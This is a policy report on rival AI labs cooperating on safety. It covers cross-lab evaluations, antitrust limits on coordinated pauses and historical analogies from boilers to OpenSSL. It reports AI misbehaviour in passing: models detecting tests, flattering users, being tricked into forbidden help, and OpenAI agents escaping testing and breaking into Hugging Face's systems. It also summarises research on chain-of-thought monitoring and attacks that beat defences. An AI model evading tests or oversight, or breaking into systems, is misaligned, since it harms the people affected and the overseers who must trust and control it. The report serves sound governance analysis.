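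The accord's signatories, by contrast, are giving themselves only four months to write minimum standards. They can move that quickly because they don't need to consult the public or satisfy a regulator. A law could combine some advantages of both approaches by permanently requiring models to pass independent tests before release and letting a public body update the tests every few months. The body would need access to unreleased models and staff who could recognise when a model was behaving differently because it had detected the test.

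## Whether rival companies can work on safety together

Rival labs were already working together on safety before they signed the White House Accord, which commits them to meet regularly about standards. They have tested each other's models, exchanged warnings about flaws and written papers together. This work required little sacrifice, because none of them had to delay a product. An agreement to delay products would require more, and it might also break American antitrust law.

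### Tests of a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company switched off some of its usual external filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in writing before they answer, behaved as well as or better than Claude overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with simulated crimes, including planning terrorist attacks and developing biological weapons. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users.

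OpenAI found that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier than o3 or o4-mini to trick into answering forbidden requests. On questions likely to produce invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Both companies published findings that favoured a competitor, which suggests that the exercise was more than advertising. But neither gave the other its weights, its training data or a say in its releases. Felstead (2025) points out in a legal paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that the tests also covered only models already on sale. A dangerous fault could therefore have reached customers before the competitor looked for it.

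The access also depended on goodwill. That same August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general use of Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

### Warnings and joint papers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, attacks on them and dangerous abilities they have found. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, so a single warning can protect several companies while the sender gives up almost nothing.

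Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. Outsiders don't know how many warnings the members have sent or whether anyone fixed a model because of them. Some of this secrecy is justified because attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and the usual time from warning to repair without describing any flaw. Its membership is another weakness, since xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, were not on the member list.

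Researchers from rival labs have been more open in their joint papers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), more than 40 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers could catch some bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. They warned that some kinds of training could make this reasoning misleading and asked developers to check for that, though the paper did not commit any company to doing so.

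*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) was also written by researchers at these three companies and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences against people who trick models into misbehaving. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The result was useful to every lab and gave none a sales advantage, which may be why the researchers' employers let them publish it.

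### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law aims to keep companies competing, because competition usually gives customers lower prices, better products and more choice. Suppose two labs each have 5 million subscribers, and both could release a better model in January. If one lab waits until July, its subscribers can move to the other. If the labs agree that both will wait, subscribers have no better model to move to, and 10 million people spend six months with a worse product. If the better model would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each of them, they lose $300 million in total.

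A lab that delays a release alone risks losing customers to its rivals. This collective action problem makes joint restraint attractive. But an agreement to delay solves the problem by leaving customers without an alternative, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it in two ways:

- They condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", without asking whether these did any good. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this group.
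- They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses, or $900 million in the example.

Labs that share a test for deception, unlike labs that agree on a delay, can still release what they like, when they like and at any price, and both products may improve. Felstead thinks such work is unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that a court would probably uphold most of it under the rule of reason. But if the labs also exchange release dates or planned prices, a court may suspect that they are coordinating their business. The most useful kind of joint testing, in which a company tests a rival's unreleased model, is also legally riskier than what OpenAI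 and Anthropic did in 2025, because the company learns something about what its rival is about to sell.

An agreement between AI labs to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was itself dangerous, and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. Labs would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint delay by saying that competition makes them careless.

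### Four ways to pause

Felstead applies these rules to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops working on it and on similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work too. They all resume once they have investigated the danger and taken precautions. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends on what makes the other developers stop.

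| Version | Why the others stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have signed a contract with one another | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each has signed separately with the same auditor, who tells them all to stop | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
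| Legal requirement | The law orders it | None |

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model fit the first row. Each slows down because it can see the other doing so and expects a race if it speeds up. They never make a deal, and American courts have held that rivals who merely respond to one another have not broken Section 1. But this restraint is hardest to sustain when companies can hide their progress. The obvious remedy is for them to tell each other about unreleased models, but such exchanges worry antitrust lawyers.

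### Amodei's request and Altman's reply

Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause before the alarm of September 2026. In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In July, leaders from several labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They said competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

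On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, which it could do alone, and give them access much like an employee's. He wrote that limiting the speed of AI progress would require coordination between companies, some forms of which would need government support. He asked the government to mediate the companies' talks or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

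Altman, who also supported a slowdown, didn't think companies needed to wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence in their safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He didn't think the three needed a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

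Amodei and Altman may both have been right, because they were discussing different things. Companies can give evaluators access and compare safety methods under existing law. An agreement to limit how fast they develop AI is much harder to defend.

Labs can also slow down separately. OpenAI paused one kind of training and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic later delayed its own next model by at least six weeks. The two companies didn't need their rivals' consent, but they couldn't stop those rivals from using the time to get ahead.

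Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement between companies to do this would be a poor trade-off. Customers would lose access to better products, a harm antitrust law is meant to prevent, while the labs would keep building more dangerous systems. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, so withholding products from customers would not have stopped them.

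### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They say the leaders' public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

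The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that private deals between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous.

The hardest thing to prove may be that there was an agreement. Four rivals endorsing the same proposal on the same day is suggestive, but they did so publicly, during a debate about what the government should do, and they disagreed about what slowing down meant. Private messages that set a date or a limit would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic has described the steps it has taken since as unilateral, which would help its defence if the evidence supports that description.

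The court has so far dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI wanted to separate from the case and take the dispute to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and in November the judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because a company's lawyers may decide that a joint project isn't worth the risk of years in court.

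### Exemption or guidance

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

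Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports both remarks but notes that the officials' model for safe cooperation, a 2014 policy statement on sharing technical information about cyberattacks, doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

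The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. It asked whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons needed special protection from antitrust law. The most common answer was that Congress should not create an exemption but that agency guidance would help. One respondent noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the engineers' case and warned against letting officials trade competition for other social goals. The Chamber did not name the respondents or count their answers, so the survey is better evidence of what experts argue than of how many hold each view.

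A company can seek guidance by describing a planned project to the Justice Department and asking how it would respond. The agencies are also writing new general guidelines on cooperation between competitors to replace the 2000 guidelines, which they withdrew in 2024, according to Felstead and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines presumed that a collaboration was lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither test would help much if most of the leading labs joined the same project. Private plaintiffs could also still sue, whatever guidance the agencies gave.

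Congress has already protected some joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to a joint research venture set up by contract. If the companies notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can collect only actual losses, which would be $300 million instead of $900 million in the earlier example. The law probably covers joint safety tests, but it does not cover agreements that restrict product sales. Felstead therefore suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

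His proposal deals with the most serious objection to a general waiver, that companies could use it to protect their profits. A 60-day pause after several labs' models fail the same public test would be hard to use that way, unlike an open-ended right to discuss "pace". But a narrow exception would also exclude the kind of slowdown Amodei wants most, which would begin before anyone has found a specific danger and give safety research time to catch up.

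A law that slowed all the labs would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs wouldn't have to agree with each other to slow down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation including limits on how fast AI could improve itself. OpenAI has also said, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic processes, not individual companies, should decide the pace of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI may find a law easier to support than slowing down on their own, since it would bind their competitors too. But laws take time to pass, and Amodei argued in September that companies should set standards together in the meantime because AI is moving faster than legislation.

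### A publicly funded laboratory

Governments could also build a laboratory that companies and universities would share. Supporters often compare the idea with CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. In 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets, called on the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Taxpayers would fund it, democratic institutions would oversee it, and it would train open models that anyone could study and use. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated in 2025 that a European laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years.

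A laboratory like LAION's would increase competition among the companies that use AI, since start-ups could build products on its models without paying a frontier lab. Universities could run experiments that only a few companies can now afford. Its researchers could also work on dangers that no customer will pay to prevent.

The strongest objection to a public laboratory is that if it trained frontier models, it would be one more competitor in the race. In Gan's model, a fourth lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. A public laboratory might feel less pressure to win, but publishing its capability research would help lagging labs catch up, which was Bostrom's worry about open science. If it released a model that turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall the copies.

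*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a secret, secure laboratory that countries would join. Member countries would ban everyone else from developing the most advanced AI, which would end the race among companies in those countries. But the plan would give one institution control of the technology, with no rival to expose its mistakes. It would also need an agreement among governments, which is much harder to reach than any contract between labs.

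A laboratory that did only safety research would avoid much of this trouble. The European estimate comes to about €10 billion a year, too little to compete with companies that together spend more than $200 billion in three months. But it is roughly 20 times what Anthropic would spend in a year on computing for safety research, if the earlier estimate of nearly $270 million for six months is about right. The laboratory would still need access to the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and companies might cut their own safety budgets in response.

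American companies could help pay for such a laboratory without a new exemption. The 1993 law covers shared research facilities, as long as the members don't use them to agree on what they will sell or when.

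## What earlier technologies show about sharing and safety

Nuclear operators and cryptographers have both shared what they know about safety, but with different audiences. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They share what they learn mainly with their rivals and keep the inspection results private. The US government chose its current encryption standard in a public contest, in which anyone in the world, including attackers, could read the cryptographers' designs and try to break them.

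Airlines, boiler makers and refrigerant users have also shared safety knowledge, some of it publicly and some in confidence. New machines, new laws and public anger usually accompanied the sharing, so it is easier to show that a technology became safer than to show why.

### Steamboat boilers and the first federal safety law

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House of Representatives told the Treasury to investigate, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994).

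Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team ran careful experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved the common belief that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded when it got hot enough. They also found that adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, contrary to the belief that it would make the pressure shoot up. The more water they added, the further the pressure fell. This mattered on a boat, because low water let the fire weaken the metal, and an engineer who believed the old theory might have been afraid to refill the boiler.

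The findings were public, but few people on the rivers saw them. The institute printed only 500 copies in addition to the version in its journal, and a decade later people arguing over the law were still confused about why boilers exploded. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a report with long extracts from the study, in a print run of 10,000.

Steamboats were becoming safer in the meantime. The table averages the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers.

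| Years | Boiler explosions per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 |
| 1833–37 | 23 |
| 1839–43 | 10 |
| 1848–52 | 8 |
| 1853–57 | 2.4 |

The rate had fallen by about 80% before the law of 1852 could have had any effect. Boatbuilders and mechanics achieved much of this through small improvements, such as the "doctor" pump. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped feeding water to the boiler whenever the boat stopped. A doctor pump kept working, which mattered because most explosions happened at or near docks, where crews kept up steam to save time. Owners had a good reason to buy one, since an explosion could destroy the boat as well as kill the passengers.

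Congress passed its first law on steamboat boilers in 1838. Local judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, and the law didn't define a safe boiler. Inspections were often careless or fraudulent, and Langlois and colleagues found no effect on explosions. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners were too poor to pay damages. The companies in the White House Accord will hire their own auditors, much as boat owners paid their inspectors.

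The 1852 steamboat law created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The law also capped the working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case and allowed inspectors to license engineers, as steamboat owners had asked. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a collective action problem, because owners could no longer undercut one another by hiring unqualified engineers.

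If the earlier trends had continued, the explosion rate from 1853 to 1860 would have averaged about 2.7 times the actual rate. The water-pressure tests probably explain much of the difference, but better pumps and gauges, and perhaps the 1849 report, may explain some of it. Inspection also failed to prevent the country's worst maritime disaster. In 1865 three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded, and more than 1,500 people died, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.)

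### One boiler code for every state

Boilers on land soon became the most dangerous. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to an insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and woodworking mills had the most explosions. To get more work out of their boilers, factory owners also raised the typical pressure from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

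In 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted rules on pressure limits and construction. Other states wrote different rules, which was a nuisance for companies that sold boilers nationally. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an industry official who said he had seen a single boiler with 22 inspection stamps.

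Boiler makers therefore stood to gain from one strict rule instead of many. Edward Meier, president of both ASME and a boiler company, proposed a common code in 1911, and ASME had manufacturers, users and government agencies write it together. Some makers objected to the pressure limits, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his business. Railway managers wanted separate inspection rules for their own boilers.

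ASME couldn't force anyone to follow the code, which drew on the knowledge of makers and users. In 1919 state inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce it uniformly, and 49 of the 50 states eventually wrote parts of it into law, according to ASME.

ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports* (2002) records 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels over ten years, or about 13 a year, compared with 259 in 1880. The two counts used different methods. The code also can't explain the whole decline, because steel and welding improved and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. But the population had grown about fivefold, so deaths per person fell even more than the annual counts.

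### Chemical makers that shared tests but not factories

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and cleaned circuit boards. They also damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the use of CFCs, and the companies that made them had to find substitutes.

Any CFC substitute had to pass years of toxicity tests. Eight producers agreed to share the testing of one candidate, HCFC-141b, according to The Scientist's *Industry Briefs*. The tests cost $2 million to $3 million, or roughly $250,000 to $375,000 per producer if split equally, and the producers expected results in five years instead of six or seven. A larger programme for other chemicals started with 13 producers (Falkner 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*).

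Different factories leave different impurities in the same chemical, so a list of a company's impurities could reveal its manufacturing process. The companies gave their lists to an independent accounting firm, which combined them into one list for each chemical. Each combined list showed every likely impurity and its highest level, but not which company it came from. Toxicologists could then decide what levels were safe for everyone.

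The companies still competed to manufacture the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, spent more than $45 million on research in 1989. Some companies developed manufacturing methods before the toxicity results were in, knowing that a bad result could waste the work. In 1988 experts predicted that new substitutes would take at least five years to reach the market, but DuPont and its British rival ICI opened the first commercial plants for the refrigerant HFC-134a in 1990. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) reports that HFC-134a cost slightly more than twice as much as CFCs, after forecasts of three to eight times as much.

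Companies stopped sharing technology when profits were at stake. When Indian producers tried to license a patented process for making HFCs, they could pay an extremely high fee, become the junior partner in a joint venture or accept limits on exports. They refused all three offers, though one Indian company later managed to make HFC-134a.

Pooled tests also left all the producers exposed to the same mistake. The tests checked whether the substitutes would poison people or harm the ozone layer, and HFCs looked good by those standards. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Falkner writes that industry and government officials largely ignored early warnings that regulators might later restrict the substitutes too. By 2015 governments were negotiating limits on HFCs.

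### Electronics companies that gave their methods away

Electronics manufacturers went further than the chemical companies. They used the solvent CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and at first they said they couldn't do without it. AT&T then worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Northern Telecom, one of AT&T's main competitors, to test 40 soldering chemicals and 14 cleaners (Meadows, 1991). According to *News focus*, the joint tests led nine companies, including Boeing, Ford and Motorola, to found the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection, with a formal agreement to work with the EPA.

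Two years later the cooperative had 17 members, each paying $25,000 a year. They published manuals, ran a database accessible from 35 countries and sent experts to Brazil, China, Mexico and the Soviet Union. Northern Telecom and Digital Equipment let the cooperative give away cleaning methods they had invented. They told Meadows that their business was electronics, not solvents, and that any profit from the methods would be small compared with the environmental benefit.

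World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Some manufacturers saved money by finding ways to make circuit boards that didn't need cleaning. The Pentagon, which had required suppliers to clean electronics with CFC-113, helped by specifying the result instead and letting them choose the method, according to the IPCC's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. A US tax on new ozone-depleting chemicals, introduced in 1990, also helped.

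The treaty alone can't explain this, because refrigerator makers were bound by it too and moved much more slowly. Their industry's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Falkner attributes the difference partly to refrigerator makers' close ties with the chemical companies, which wanted to sell them a replacement. Electronics companies didn't depend on those suppliers, and the solvent was only a small part of their products' cost, so they had little to lose by sharing.

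But without the treaty, both groups might have done little. A panel of experts that the EPA convened in 1988 found that the biggest obstacle to selling substitutes was the lack of worldwide limits on CFCs. A company that developed a more expensive chemical needed to know that its customers couldn't keep buying cheaper CFCs.

### Airlines that pooled their near misses

Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, 110 on ValuJet Flight 592 and 230 on TWA Flight 800. The following year a White House commission told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cut the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years, according to ASIAS, the data-sharing programme that later grew out of this effort. Government and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past crashes to find common causes and agreed on voluntary changes to address them.

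The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% in the team's first ten years, according to MITRE, a nonprofit that analyses the data. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a 95% fall in deaths per 100 million passengers over 20 years. Both organisations helped run the effort and have an interest in its success. The starting point also followed an unusually bad year, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, and newer aircraft had better warning systems. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a fall this large over two decades.

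As crashes became rare, the team had too few to learn from, so it needed to study flights that had almost gone wrong. Airlines already had two voluntary sources of this information (NHTSA, 2016). Pilots and other staff reported mistakes and hazards, and airlines analysed data from aircraft recorders. In 2007 the FAA and the industry launched ASIAS to combine such records from many airlines.

Suppose a confusing runway layout leads one flight in 100,000 to line up with the wrong runway. An airline with 50,000 flights a year would see this about once every two years, and might blame the pilot. If 45 such airlines pooled their records, they would see 22 or 23 cases a year and could find out what the cases had in common. *Safety Data Sharing*, from the business aviation trade association NBAA, makes the same argument to small operators, whose own flights produce too little data to reveal their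 risks. Members can also compare themselves with the rest of the industry.

People would report little if their reports led to punishment or bad publicity, so ASIAS removes identifying details from the data before pooling them. The FAA generally doesn't punish people for honest mistakes that they report through its voluntary programmes, and a 1996 law lets it keep information confidential when airlines volunteer it. Even so, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, by the time 45 airlines had joined ASIAS, only 15 members had come from the part of general aviation it was trying to recruit, where some operators feared that someone would misuse the data.

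The industry keeps near misses confidential, so passengers can't look up an airline's record of them. Passengers still benefit from the resulting changes, and they can read crash reports, which government investigators publish with the airline's name.

### Nuclear operators that inspected one another

After Three Mile Island, American electricity companies knew that they shared a reputation. The title of the main study of what happened next, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position. Within months, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of its own staff and experts from other companies to inspect each plant.

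The teams tell the plant's managers what they found and rate its performance. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums, as Trout hoped an insurer of AI companies would do. The public doesn't see the reports. A campaign group asked the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for its copies of some of INPO's reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret.

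The companies had little to lose by helping each other improve safety. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so a plant in Ohio didn't lose customers when one in Florida became safer and more reliable.

INPO's president said in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. Such shutdowns are a sign of something going wrong, but they are a better measure of everyday reliability than of the risk of a meltdown. Avoiding them also makes money, because a plant earns nothing while shut down.

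Rees considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success, but others give it less credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants, and to the stricter regulation that followed the accident. POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, found in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* that the NRC let serious safety problems continue for years.

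Self-regulation seems to have needed a regulator behind it. INPO had privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the company replaced the plant's top managers only after the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer reviews could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. More than 20 years of peer reviews and federal inspections hadn't prevented it. Because the peer reviews are secret, outsiders couldn't spot what the reviewers had missed.

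### A secret cipher and a public one

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government's first public standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), dates from 1977. IBM designed it with advice from the government's codebreakers at the National Security Agency (NSA). Anyone could read the finished method, but IBM and the NSA kept some of the reasons for its design secret.

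Many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Around 1990, two Israeli researchers published a powerful new attack on ciphers, which DES resisted unusually well. One of DES's designers at IBM later revealed that the team had known about the attack in 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. Keeping this secret protected a good design choice, but it also left users unable to tell, for more than a decade, whether the design had been strengthened or sabotaged.

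The real weakness of DES was its key length, which was public. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, and critics said from the start that this was too few. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key by trial and error in under three days.

By then the government had begun to look for a replacement, this time through an open international competition run by NIST, the federal standards agency. Over three years, cryptographers submitted 15 designs, published their reasoning and tried to break each other's work. In October 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgians, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Its shortest key has 128 bits, 72 more than a DES key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying them all would take 2^72 (nearly 5 billion trillion) times as long as for DES. In the first 20 years of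 AES, nobody published a practical way to break the full cipher.

The contestants had agreed to give up royalties if they won. They competed for prestige, which a cryptographer could also earn by breaking a rival's design. Companies gained a cipher they could use free of charge and had good reason to trust. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) estimated that AES had brought benefits worth about $8.9 billion and cost NIST $127 million, according to a passage quoted in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Schneier, 2019). The estimate is based on a survey with 169 respondents and measures economic value, not the number of attacks that AES prevented.

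Federal agencies had to use the chosen standard, which gave it a large market from the start. Private companies adopted it voluntarily.

### Heartbleed and the code that nobody checked

AES is only useful if software applies it correctly. Around half a million websites relied on OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts connections, to apply it. Anyone could read OpenSSL's code, and thousands of large companies used it. Yet in April 2014 researchers announced that a mistake in the code, which they called Heartbleed, had allowed attackers to steal passwords and encryption keys for two years.

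One computer could test whether another was still connected by sending it a short message to repeat, along with the message's length. The mistake was that OpenSSL didn't check that the length was right. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back that letter plus nearly 64,000 characters of whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory.

Schneier explains in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that a German graduate student introduced the Heartbleed bug in 2011 while working on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer, and that one other person approved it. None of the companies that used the code had paid anyone to review it properly. According to Communications of the ACM, OpenSSL's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. It earned the rest of its money from consulting, which took time away from checking the code.

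Like the wood stoves, this was a collective action problem, because a company that paid for a thorough review would mostly have protected others. It took a worldwide emergency, Heartbleed, to get 19 companies to promise about $200,000 each, a trivial sum for companies of their size. The money, almost $4 million in total, was for essential open-source projects. Part of it paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?*.

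OpenSSL was at least as open as the AES contest, but only the contest gave skilled people a reason to look for mistakes, a deadline for finding them and a judge who would act on what they found. Openness did help after the fault in OpenSSL was found, since anyone could confirm it and check the repair.

### Conditions that helped people share

The table compares the cases on four conditions. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

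| Case | Visibility of failures | Shared reputation | Legal compulsion | Reward for being first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | High | Weak | Weak in 1838, strong later | Small |
| CFC substitutes | Low without scientific instruments | Moderate | Strong | Large for chemical makers, small for electronics companies |
| Airlines | High for crashes, low for near misses | Strong | Strong | Small |
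| Nuclear plants | High for major accidents, low for smaller faults | Very strong | Strong | Almost none |
| AES | Low until someone publishes an attack | Weak | Federal agencies only | Prestige, but no royalties |
| OpenSSL | Low for two years | Weak | None | None for checking code |

The clearest difference between the five successes and OpenSSL is that the successes were backed by legal compulsion. The Montreal Protocol gave chemical companies a market for substitutes, state laws made the boiler code binding on makers who disliked it, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored its peers. Compulsion wasn't enough under the law of 1838, because nobody had defined a safe boiler and the inspector's income depended on the owner.

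A strong reward for being first did not stop rivals from sharing, but it limited what they shared. The chemical companies pooled toxicity tests because every producer needed the results, and the results revealed little about how to run a factory. They kept secret the manufacturing processes that would decide who won. Only the electronics companies, which didn't sell solvents, gave away their methods.

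Shared reputation mattered most to the nuclear operators and the airlines. The public tends to blame the whole industry for an accident, so each company had a reason to care about its least safe competitor. Customers did not fear OpenSSL's users as a group, and most had never heard of the program before 2014.

Whether to share in private or in public depended mainly on who was likely to find the mistakes. Only the crew and the airline knew about most of what went wrong on a flight, and they would have said less if they had expected newspapers to report it. The best attack on a cipher could come from a stranger in another country, so NIST had to make the design public. Because of its secrecy, the nuclear industry went without that kind of help, but publishing every plant's faults might have made managers less frank with the visiting teams.

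These cases are also famous largely because sharing worked. Fewer histories cover industries in which rivals tried to share safety knowledge and gave up, so five successes are weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Much AI safety work, such as training from human feedback, is harder to separate from commercial secrets than toxicity tests were. The closest match to the pooled toxicity tests would be shared tests for dangerous abilities, since every lab needs them and they reveal little about how to train a model. Labs could use the accounting firm's method to build these tests, sending descriptions of their models' failures to an independent body that would merge them into a single list for everyone to test against.

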